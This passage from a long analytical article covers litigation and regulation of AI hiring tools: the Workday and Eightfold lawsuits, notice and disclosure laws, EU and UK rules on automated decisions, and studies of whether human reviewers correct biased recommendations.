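In the same order, Lin allowed a plaintiff with asthma who has survived cancer to argue that the software screened her out based on indirect signs of disability, such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed two other claims, one about Asian American applicants and one about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them. She did not decide whether those claims were true.

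Workday calls the allegations false. A spokesperson told HR Dive that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and look only at job qualifications, not at "protected traits like race, age, or disability". Lin has already dismissed the charge of intentional discrimination, which this would have answered well. The remaining claims depend on the software's results, not on which traits it looks at.

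### Workday's case against group treatment

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to approve a class action in addition to the collective. People have to sign up for a collective, but a class can include everyone who fits its description. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the plaintiffs accuse Workday of training its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could repeat any bias in earlier hiring. Workday denies this.

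Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, both summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In the first it opposes the class, and in the second it asks Lin to break up the age collective. The first filing lists three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to reconsider. Workday says that two different companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up. One of these companies is presumably HiredScore, which Workday acquired. In 2025 Lin included HiredScore's AI features in the collective and postponed the argument that they are a separate product.

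The differences between the features are a problem for the plaintiffs. Someone Spotlight ranks low is still on the recruiter's list, while someone Fetch overlooks may never learn of the vacancy. Showing that one feature disadvantages older people would reveal little about the others. The plaintiffs could divide the class by feature, but they would then need separate evidence for each.

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that it only supplied the software and made none of the disputed decisions. It argues that recruiters and managers at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court could decide only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If Lin accepts this, agent liability will be of little practical use to applicants with many rejections, because they would have to prove how each recruiter used each list. The plaintiffs' best reply is the one Lin gave in 2025, that the alleged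 harm comes from the unequal score. A biased score puts older applicants at a disadvantage at every employer that considers it, even if some give it more weight than others.

### What the data can show

In the second filing, Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. This is plausible for many of them, because employers can use Workday without its AI. *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Marbella, 2026) reports that the City of Baltimore and parts of the University of Maryland system told the Baltimore Sun they use the platform without AI screening.

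To support the point, Workday cites written statements in which the plaintiffs describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the three features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday says the plaintiffs report the same results from both groups, either a rejection or no reply.

The comparison weakens one of the plaintiffs' arguments, because people who took silence or a quick rejection as a sign of AI had the same experience with employers that had left the features off. It is much weaker evidence that the features make no difference, because people join this kind of case after employers reject them, and their statements can't show how often other applicants succeeded. Suppose 100 older people apply to employers with a feature turned on and 95 fail, while another 100 apply to employers with it turned off and 90 fail. The feature has made failure more common, but if only those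 who failed join the lawsuit, everyone in both groups reports a rejection or silence, and the groups look identical.

A better test would compare how often older and younger people with similar qualifications received a "strong" or "good" among all the applicants to an employer that had turned on Candidate Skills Match. This would show whether the software treats older applicants worse. Checking whether recruiters interviewed fewer of the people with low grades would then show whether the grades affect who gets an interview.

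Nobody has published such a test. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causes. Lin has not ruled on this account. Applicants' graduation years could stand in for age, as she suggested in 2025. But the plaintiffs have to prove a significant difference between age groups and connect it to the software, so missing data hurts them more than Workday.

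Workday says that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs can't see the test data. A magistrate judge ruled on 29 May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Outsiders therefore can't check Workday's assurance, though the ruling doesn't imply that the results were bad.

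Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members can still sue, but only individually, and few lawyers would take on a large software company over one person's lost chance of an interview.

### Who enforces the law on disparate impact

Early in the case, the federal government supported Mobley's claim in a brief that the EEOC filed in 2024. The EEOC argued that a software company can be an employer's agent if it runs a selection procedure for the employer and the employer relies on the results, as *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* explains. The brief cited the EEOC's guidance on AI and adverse impact, which the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

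In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from enforcing disparate-impact law, and Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the result as "a fractured legal landscape". The Justice Department issued a memorandum on the subject in June 2026, and state attorneys general replied in September.

Supporters of the federal policy argue that disparate-impact law pushes employers to balance their numbers by race and sex to avoid lawsuits, which may itself mean treating individuals differently because of those traits. This objection is serious against a rule based only on pass rates, but weaker against a law that lets an employer keep a test with unequal results after showing that the test is related to the job. Without disparate-impact law, an applicant rejected by a model that has learned to mark down early graduation years would have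 to prove that somebody intended to discriminate, even though the model itself has no intentions.

An executive order can change what federal agencies do, but it can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But they must do so without an agency that can demand an employer's records, and the Workday case shows how hard that can be. In January, Lin wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not demanded documents from any of them, although they had repeatedly acknowledged that this evidence was central to keeping the collective together.

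States can also enforce their own laws. In California, civil rights regulations on automated decisions in employment have applied since 1 October 2025. They cover software that helps a person decide as well as software that decides alone, so an employer can't avoid them by having a manager approve a ranked list. They define an agent to include a company that screens applicants for an employer, even through an automated system. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, which should make it easier for future plaintiffs to get the data missing from the Workday case. The regulations also make evidence of whether a company tested for bias relevant to a claim or a defence. A company that wants credit for its tests may therefore have to disclose information of the kind Workday has kept secret.

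Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), which calls it the strictest provision on employers' liability in any state. That probably overstates its effect, because federal law already prevented employers from escaping liability by handing their hiring to somebody else. The law may still discourage employers from trying the argument, and it gives the applicant ranked 300th a clear answer to an employer who blames the software. But it applies to employers, so a person rejected by 100 firms would still have to bring 100 separate claims, or sue the software company under some other law.

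## The objection that applicants are scored without being told

Most people in the age-discrimination collective action against Workday cannot check whether its AI scored them, because nobody told them. Erin Kistler, a Los Angeles product manager who is suing a different software company, told the New York Times, "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me", according to the National Law Review.

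People can raise this objection even if the scores are accurate and unbiased. Some think anyone an employer scores is entitled to know about it. Others point out that applicants can't find mistakes in a score they can't see.

Employers can reply that applicants never had such a right against recruiters, who don't explain their decision when they skim a CV and put it aside. This is a fair answer to people who want openness as a matter of principle, unless they would demand it of recruiters too. It is weaker on the practical point, because software produces a written score that the employer could easily send to the applicant, while a recruiter's passing impression leaves no record to share.

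### Notice, criteria, access and correction

People who ask for openness may want to be told that the employer uses AI, to know the criteria it applies, to see their own data and score, or to have errors corrected. Suppose the 58-year-old woman whom the software ranked 300th out of 500 was applying to be a payroll manager. She ran a payroll department from 2003 to 2024, but the software misread the start date on her CV as 2023 and credited her with one year of experience instead of 21.

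If she gets only notice, she knows before applying that software will read her CV. She can take out the table listing her jobs, ask for an adjustment if she has a disability, or apply somewhere else. After the rejection she may suspect the software, but she doesn't know that it got a date wrong.

If the employer also tells her the criteria, she learns that the software looks for five years' experience running a payroll. She can then put "21 years" in her opening line, which might rescue the application. She can also object to any criterion that has nothing to do with the job. If she learns the criteria only after the rejection, she will be more puzzled, because she meets them.

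With access, she can ask for her record and find "experience: 1 year" next to a score of 41%. Telling her that she is being scored, and on what criteria, would not reveal this mistake, because all 500 applicants are told the same thing. Access alone, however, doesn't oblige anyone to correct it.

With a right to correction, the applicant can have the date changed and, if the employer cooperates, her application scored again. The new score helps her only while the job is open. Once the job is filled, the correction helps only if the software company keeps her record and uses it for her next application.

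None of this would help much if the software had read every date correctly and marked her down for graduating in the 1980s. Her record would be accurate, and she couldn't see a pattern from her score alone. She would need to know how often older and younger applicants pass.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Kistler and another Californian, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026. Eightfold sells recruitment software to more than 100 employers, including Microsoft and PayPal. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Sagafi, Aaronson and colleagues (2026), argue that Eightfold sells secret reports on jobseekers and that a 1970 law already regulates such reports. The plaintiffs don't accuse Eightfold of discrimination.

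The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data, and internet and device activity to profile applicants' behaviour, attitudes and intelligence. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert". Employers see a match score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and typically review only high-ranking applicants.

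Sagafi and colleagues base their account of the scoring on a post by an Eightfold engineer. A language model first compares the meaning of the CV with that of the job description, so a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company can match an advert for a data scientist at an insurer. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, and how similar the applicant is to the hiring manager and to high performers in the same job. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into a score.

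Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience. On 17 December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through links that contained "eightfold.ai/careers". She didn't get an interview for either. Her lawyers can't say what score she received, and they allege only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold gathered her location and browsing data. These gaps make the case harder to assess, but they also illustrate her complaint, since she had no way to see her record before suing.

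The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies that compile information about people, such as criminal background checks, for lenders, insurers and employers. Under the Act, a "consumer report" includes a communication about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" if a consumer reporting agency supplies it for use in deciding whether to hire them. A "consumer reporting agency" is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee, to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs say that a match score is a consumer report and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

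If they are right, an employer and Eightfold would have to take these steps:

1. The employer tells the applicant, in a separate document, that it will obtain a report, and the applicant authorises it.
2. The employer certifies to Eightfold that it has done this and will follow the remaining rules, and Eightfold gives the employer a summary of applicants' rights.
3. Eightfold follows reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible.
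4. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer sends that person a copy and a description of their rights.
5. If the applicant disputes something, Eightfold investigates, corrects any error and notifies the employer.

The payroll manager would therefore see the wrong date before losing the job. The Act lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their files, but an employer about to reject someone must give that person a copy of the report. The plaintiffs argue that the score is part of that report.

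It is less clear how these steps would work with a ranked list. Nobody decides to reject the applicant in 300th place, so there is no obvious moment to send the copy. Sagafi and colleagues count a lower ranking as an adverse action in itself. Under that definition, an employer would have to send all 500 applicants their reports before looking at the list.

### Eightfold's defence

Eightfold moved the case to federal court and in April asked the judge to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that it makes software employers build into their own systems for internal use. In July Eightfold added that it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports. It called the Act "a lasting solution — just to a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).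 Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports that Eightfold has also denied scraping social media.

The plaintiffs say Eightfold's privacy policy confirms that the company takes professional data from LinkedIn, GitHub and other sites to build candidate profiles. The two sides may partly be describing different things, since Eightfold could train its model on public data about millions of people and still score Kistler only on her own CV. A trial could establish which data it used to score her, but a ruling on a motion to dismiss won't.

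Even if Eightfold used only her CV, its software would still have evaluated her, and the Act's definition includes "evaluating". In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that helps enforce the Act, said a company could meet this definition if it generated scores using data from other employers or public sources. A model trained on many customers' hiring results would seem to fit. The Trump administration withdrew this guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw, but the statute's wording hasn't changed.

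This reading of the Act risks covering almost any hosted recruitment software, because even a program that sorts applicants by years of experience evaluates information for an employer who pays a fee. *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, suggests a way to limit it. The paper argues that the case for calling something a consumer report gets stronger as the software moves from organising facts, such as job titles and dates, to inferring personal qualities. Predicting someone's future job titles goes well beyond organising facts.

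Earlier rulings differ on what counts as a consumer report. In 2015 a magistrate judge in California found that LinkedIn's reference searches were not consumer reports, because they only showed employers who might know a candidate, and employers still had to contact those people to learn anything (Mintz, 2015). Severson & Werson report that in 2021 a judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss a claim against MyLife, a website that told anyone who searched for a certain jobseeker that he had "Court or Arrest Records". A match score resembles the MyLife page more than the LinkedIn search, because the employer can act on it straight away.

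Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the arguments on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green published *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) in about early September, and Mills (2026) still treated the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* on 1 October. She may also have to decide whether the scores fall under an exemption for information that comes "solely" from dealings between the applicant and the company making the report. A score that draws on other people's careers would probably not qualify.

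A great deal of money depends on her decision. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so a class of a million applicants with one violation each could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. But the Supreme Court held in 2007 that a company doesn't violate the Act wilfully if it follows a reasonable reading that turns out to be wrong. No court had applied the Act to AI match scores, so Eightfold could lose on the meaning of "consumer report" and still avoid most of the damages. Applicants would still gain the right to see and dispute their scores.

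TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs are stretching an old law and that legislators should settle the matter. Most of the laws legislators have passed on it so far give applicants less protection than the 1970 Act would.

### What the notice laws provide

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to give applicants ten business days' notice before using an automated tool and to tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. An applicant can ask what type of data the tool collects and where that data comes from, but has no right to be told their score. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, although the employer doesn't have to offer one.

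The city also requires employers to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares pass rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it wouldn't help the payroll manager show age bias. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though anyone suing for discrimination could use that ratio as evidence.

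Even a good ratio can mislead, according to a Stanford study of differences by race and role that Dunham (2026) describes in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants apply for each of two jobs. The tool passes 20 Black and 40 White applicants for one job, and 40 Black and 20 White applicants for the other. An audit that combines the jobs finds 60 passes in each group and a ratio of 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.50.

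Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. In May the state proposed detailed rules that would have required the notice to name the product, its purpose and the categories of data, but it withdrew them in June. Ontario's rule, which took effect the same month as the Illinois requirement, requires employers with at least 25 staff to state in public job adverts whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants, and one sentence in the advert is enough to comply.

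Colorado passed a much stricter law in 2024, but no employer ever had to comply with it. The state postponed it, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the compulsory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. According to Epstein Becker Green, the new law focuses on notice and disclosure and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Connecticut will require more detailed notices from October 2027. These must include the categories of personal data the software analyses, how it assesses them, and the software's trade name, which applicants can use to find out which company to ask.

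Under EU and British data protection law, applicants are already entitled to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them, normally within a month of asking. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning should cover a match score. Applicants can also have inaccurate facts corrected, so the payroll manager could get her start date changed, but she couldn't demand a better score just because she disagreed with it.

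People have a right to know the logic behind a decision only if it was solely automated. In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. British courts may consider that ruling but don't have to follow it.

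The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Employers who use such software will have to tell every applicant, and people seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the software's role. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Parliament and the member states' governments both backed 2 December 2027 as the new date.

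| Law | Notice | Criteria | Own data and score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yes | Yes | Type and source of data only | No |
| Illinois | Yes | Not settled | No | No |
| Ontario | Yes, in the advert | No | No | No |
| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Yes | Yes | Categories of data only | No |
| EU and UK data protection law | Solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions | Yes, on request | Yes, for facts |
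| EU AI Act, once in force | Yes | Partly, after a decision | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it applies | Yes | No | Yes, before rejection | Yes |

### Whether employers comply

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices that New York City's notice law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a person's judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does this, so one that says its recruiters merely consider the score can avoid publishing either document.

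The state comptroller's audit of December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective", with misrouted complaints and superficial reviews, according to Mills. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one likely violation, while the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city had relied on complaints to decide where to investigate, but received only two in two years. This approach was never likely to work, since applicants who receive no notice usually have no reason to think one was due. Mills reports that the city has investigated on its own initiative since January 2026 and has issued its first real fines, of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

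Disclosure can still help people who never read it. Few jobseekers would look for a company's page about its matching model, but lawyers and researchers do. Sagafi and colleagues took the 0-to-5 scale from such a page on Eightfold's website. Eightfold apparently published the page because of the New York law.

### Whether notice changes what applicants do

Many people told Pew that they would rather avoid employers that use AI in hiring. A notice in the job advert lets them do so, but only while some employers don't use AI. If nine in ten adverts carry the notice, anyone who avoids those employers gives up 90% of the vacancies.

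Experiments give better evidence than surveys because they record what applicants do. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry. AI assessment narrowed the gap between the shares of men and women who completed their applications, and the paper's surveys suggest that some women expected less bias from AI than from a human evaluator. Telling applicants about AI screening can therefore attract some as well as put others off, and an employer who fears losing everyone who dislikes AI may be too pessimistic. The result comes from one male-dominated industry, so it might not hold for nursing or retail.

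Telling people that AI will assess them also changes how they present themselves. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse report twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought that AI would assess them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down intuition and emotion, because they assumed that AI gives more weight to analysis. A notice meant to help applicants could therefore lead someone applying to be a care worker to hide the qualities the employer wants.

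### Cost, trade secrets and gaming

Sending a notice takes an employer very little work, but handling disputes takes more. If software rejects 440 of 500 applicants and 5% of those rejected challenge their records, the 22 disputes would take five and a half hours at 15 minutes each. The employer might also have to keep the job open in the meantime, which could matter more than the hours to a shop that needs someone by Monday. Employers who recruit remotely across the United States also have to write a different notice for each state.

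Software companies also worry about their trade secrets. This is a good reason not to publish a model's exact weights, but applicants rarely need them. The payroll manager needs to see one wrong date and one score, and a competitor would learn little from either. Competitors can also study a product by submitting invented CVs to it, as Privacy International did. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that a company can't refuse an explanation simply by calling it a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

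A harder problem is that the employer may have no true explanation to give. The products that Privacy International tested offered little or no explanation. A language model will write a reason if asked, but the reason can be false, as it sometimes was in the tests by Castleman and colleagues. An applicant who spent a weekend reformatting a CV because of a false explanation would be worse off than one who received none.

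Employers fear that applicants who know the criteria will write whatever scores well. The risk depends on the criterion. Applicants can't get a nursing licence just by learning that the job requires one, and disclosing the requirement saves everyone time. A score for being "adaptable" is easy to inflate by using the word, but applicants can already guess that employers like adaptable people. Keeping such a criterion secret mainly favours applicants who can pay someone to tell them what the software rewards.

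## The demand that a person make the decision

The payroll manager could learn the criteria, see her score and have the wrong date corrected, and still object that no person at the firm ever considered her. She might think that a person would decide better, or that an employer owes applicants a person's consideration even if the result is the same. (The Americans who told Pew that they preferred a human touch could have meant either.)

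### Better decisions and owed consideration

The claim that people decide better is about results, so evidence can count against it. Cowgill's experiment found good engineers whom the human screeners would have rejected. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) reports that in another field study, by Pisanelli (2022), automated CV screening cut the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with screening by recruiters. Someone who wants a person to decide only to get better decisions should accept software wherever it does better, or ask for the combination of people and software that makes the fewest mistakes.

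Suppose a firm's software and its recruiter would make the same decision on every application anyone could send, and both would reject 425 of the firm's 500 applicants. If they agreed only on those 500, an applicant could still argue that the recruiter might decide better by responding to something unusual in a different application. Agreement on every possible application rules out that argument and isolates the claim that applicants are owed a person's consideration. The firm uses the software, and nobody reads the 425 rejected applications. Has the firm wronged those applicants?

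Workers who would accept AI screening if it made the same decisions as a person object only to its results. But there is a case for objecting even if the decisions would be the same. A defendant convicted without a hearing has a complaint even if a hearing would have ended in the same verdict. Similarly, an applicant who spends a weekend on a covering letter writes it for somebody to read, and may feel that the firm shows contempt by having nobody read it.

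The best reply is that the firm could have closed the vacancy after 100 applications and left the other 400 unread, and few people think that this would wrong anyone. If an employer may refuse to read an application, it is hard to see how it can owe every applicant a reading. The comparison with a court is also weaker than it looks, because a defendant can answer the accusation at a hearing, but an applicant has no chance to respond while a recruiter skims a CV for 31 seconds.

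This reply answers the claim that employers have a duty to read every application, but it doesn't answer a narrower claim. An employer who closes a vacancy early hasn't judged the people it turns away, whereas one whose software gives the payroll manager a score of 41% has judged her. She can reasonably want somebody at the firm to answer for that judgement by explaining it, listening to her and changing it if it is wrong. That person need not have read her application beforehand. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) note in *No Thoughts Just AI*, citing Binns (2022), that the usual arguments for involving a person include accountability and reasoning that people can challenge.

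### Four ways to involve a recruiter

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this definition must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes match scores. Meaningful human review requires a person with the information, time and authority to change the result. The ICO asks whether the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Helping to design the software or choose its settings is not enough, because that happens before anyone applies.

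If the system automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60, no person takes part in those rejections, so they are solely automated even if a manager chose the cutoff.

A recruiter might instead receive a list of 425 proposed rejections and approve them all with one click. She has the authority to change any of them, but even if she spends ten minutes scrolling through the list first, each applicant gets about 1.4 seconds, too little time to consider anyone. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping and treats the rejections as solely automated.

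A recruiter who reads only the top 25 of 500 applications makes a real decision about those 25 but not about the other 475. The ICO expects meaningful human involvement for every candidate, not just the high scorers. The employer eventually turns down the applicant in 300th place, and only her score separates her from the people whose applications were read, though the employer might argue that nobody decided anything about her.

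If the recruiter in this case had read 25 applications at random, the other 475 would have gone unread, but probably without any automated "decision", since the ICO reserves that word for an outcome reached through consideration or analysis. With 50 suitable people among the 500, a random 25 would include only two or three of them, and a decent ranking would find more. The law therefore puts heavier duties on the more accurate method. An employer could fairly find this strange, although it makes some sense because a random draw can't be biased against older applicants and doesn't judge anyone unfit.

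Finally, a recruiter might read every application with the software's score hidden, so that a person makes every decision. This goes further than the ICO requires, since in its example of meaningful involvement the recruiter sees the scores and weighs them against the candidates' answers and CVs. The employer can still use the scores afterwards, by having someone reread the applications where the recruiter's decision and the score differed. But at three minutes each, reading 500 applications takes 25 hours, so the employer gets a second opinion and saves no time. The ICO acknowledges the tension between human involvement and employers' reason for buying these tools, which is to reduce human labour.

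### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's introductory text cites "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Where the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to intervene.

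A company that sells scores could try to avoid this demand by saying that its customers make the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice considered that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

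The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how the score was produced. A rejected job applicant can face the same gap when the employer can't explain a match score and the software company says it didn't reject anyone.

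The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court relied on the finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

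The ruling matters most for recruiters who approve rejections in bulk or read only the top 25 applications. The score itself could then count as the automated decision, and the recruiter's later approval would not protect the employer. But the phrase "draws strongly" is open to interpretation. If a recruiter interviews a third of the low scorers, the score clearly doesn't determine the outcome as it did at the bank. SCHUFA also builds its own records on people, whereas a recruitment software company may just process applications on the employer's instructions. In that case, the employer would probably carry most of the legal responsibility.

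European regulators have chosen automated recruitment decisions as the subject of their coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, and Britain has since changed its version of Article 22.

### Britain's change from a ban to a right of challenge

The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, which have applied to decisions since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer no longer needs to meet one of the three exceptions before letting software reject applicants. While the Act was still a bill, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about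 them without meaningful human involvement.

The old approach was closer to the view that employers owe it to applicants to have a person consider them from the start. The new one fits the narrower claim that someone must be accountable for the decision afterwards.

A ban remains for decisions based even partly on especially sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership. This could affect more employers than it seems to, because CVs mention cancer treatment, church work and years as a union representative, and a language model that grades the whole text processes all of it. An employer could argue that the score didn't depend on those lines, but would struggle to prove it. The main way around the ban is explicit consent, but the ICO says consent is unlikely to be an appropriate basis for handling applicants' data in most recruitment. It is uncertain how strictly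 regulators or courts will read this part of the Act.

The Act also lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement. A future government could decide whether reading the top 25 applications is enough.

The ICO collected the evidence for its March 2026 report mostly while the old Article 22 was still in force, but it regards the new safeguards as a clarification of the old ones. More than 30 employers agreed to talk to the ICO, which did not examine what happened to individual applicants. Most of the employers had not put the safeguards in place because they believed their software only supported human decisions. According to the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, two offered a human review, but only as a general way of settling disputes. Another told rejected candidates that they could ask for a person to intervene, but had no procedure for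 handling such requests.

Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely queried or contested a decision. The ICO could not say why, but the small number of challenges is poor evidence that candidates were satisfied. Like applicants in New York, many may not have known there was anything to complain about.

The ICO wrote to the 16 employers that were probably making such decisions, and they committed to acting on its recommendations. Its guidance was still a draft in June. Regulations that took effect in May also require the ICO to produce a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was still collecting evidence for the code in October.

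### What a British applicant can ask for

The payroll manager can begin by asking the employer whether a person considered her application before it was rejected. If nobody did, the Act entitles her to information about the decision, a chance to make her case, the intervention of a person, and a way to contest the result. The information has to be about her own case. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance says it must let her "meaningfully understand the decision", and repeating the privacy notice is not enough. She could then point out that she ran a payroll department for 21 years, and a person with the power to reinstate her application would have to consider that.

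She can't insist that a person make the original decision, and the Act doesn't require the employer to keep the job open while it reviews her case. If the employer says a recruiter was involved, these four rights don't apply unless she can show otherwise. She would still have her ordinary rights to see and correct her data, and could complain to the ICO.

A right that people have to claim will also miss most mistakes. ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, older draft guidance from before the Act, gives the example of a firm with 20,000 applications and software that is 99.9% accurate. The ICO expects the software to eliminate 20 suitable candidates, who could then challenge the decision. (Strictly, 99.9% accuracy means 20 mistakes of any kind, and some of them might be unsuitable people whom the software passed.)

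Real software may be far less accurate. In the earlier worked example, the software rejected 20 suitable people out of 500 applicants. At the same rates, it would reject 17,000 of 20,000 applicants, including 800 suitable people. If 5% of those rejected asked for a review, and suitable people were no more likely to ask than others, the employer would have 850 cases to review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take over 212 hours and include only 40 of the 800 suitable people.

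The ICO's solution is to tell candidates that the software removes only people who fail the minimum criteria, so that anyone rejected despite meeting them knows to object. This works for a requirement such as a nursing licence, but not for a match score, because an applicant can't tell that she got 41% when she deserved 70%.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the software when it is wrong. Wilson and colleagues tested whether people do this, using 528 participants recruited online in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White men and two of them Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The researchers included a fifth candidate, whose CV was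 written for a different job, to check that participants were paying attention and to disguise the purpose of the study.

In the first round participants saw only the CVs. In the other three they also saw recommendations that supposedly came from AI but that the researchers had set. One of these rounds was neutral, recommending one White candidate and one non-White candidate. Another had a moderate bias, based mostly on the bias of three real language models of the kind that ranks CVs. The other had a severe bias, recommending both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other. The study used 16 jobs, ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and the analysis covered 1,526 rounds.

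Because participants had to choose three people, they had to favour one side. These are the researchers' estimates for the eight high-status jobs:

| Recommendation | Chance that participants chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other candidates | 25% |
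| Severe bias towards the other candidates | 9% |

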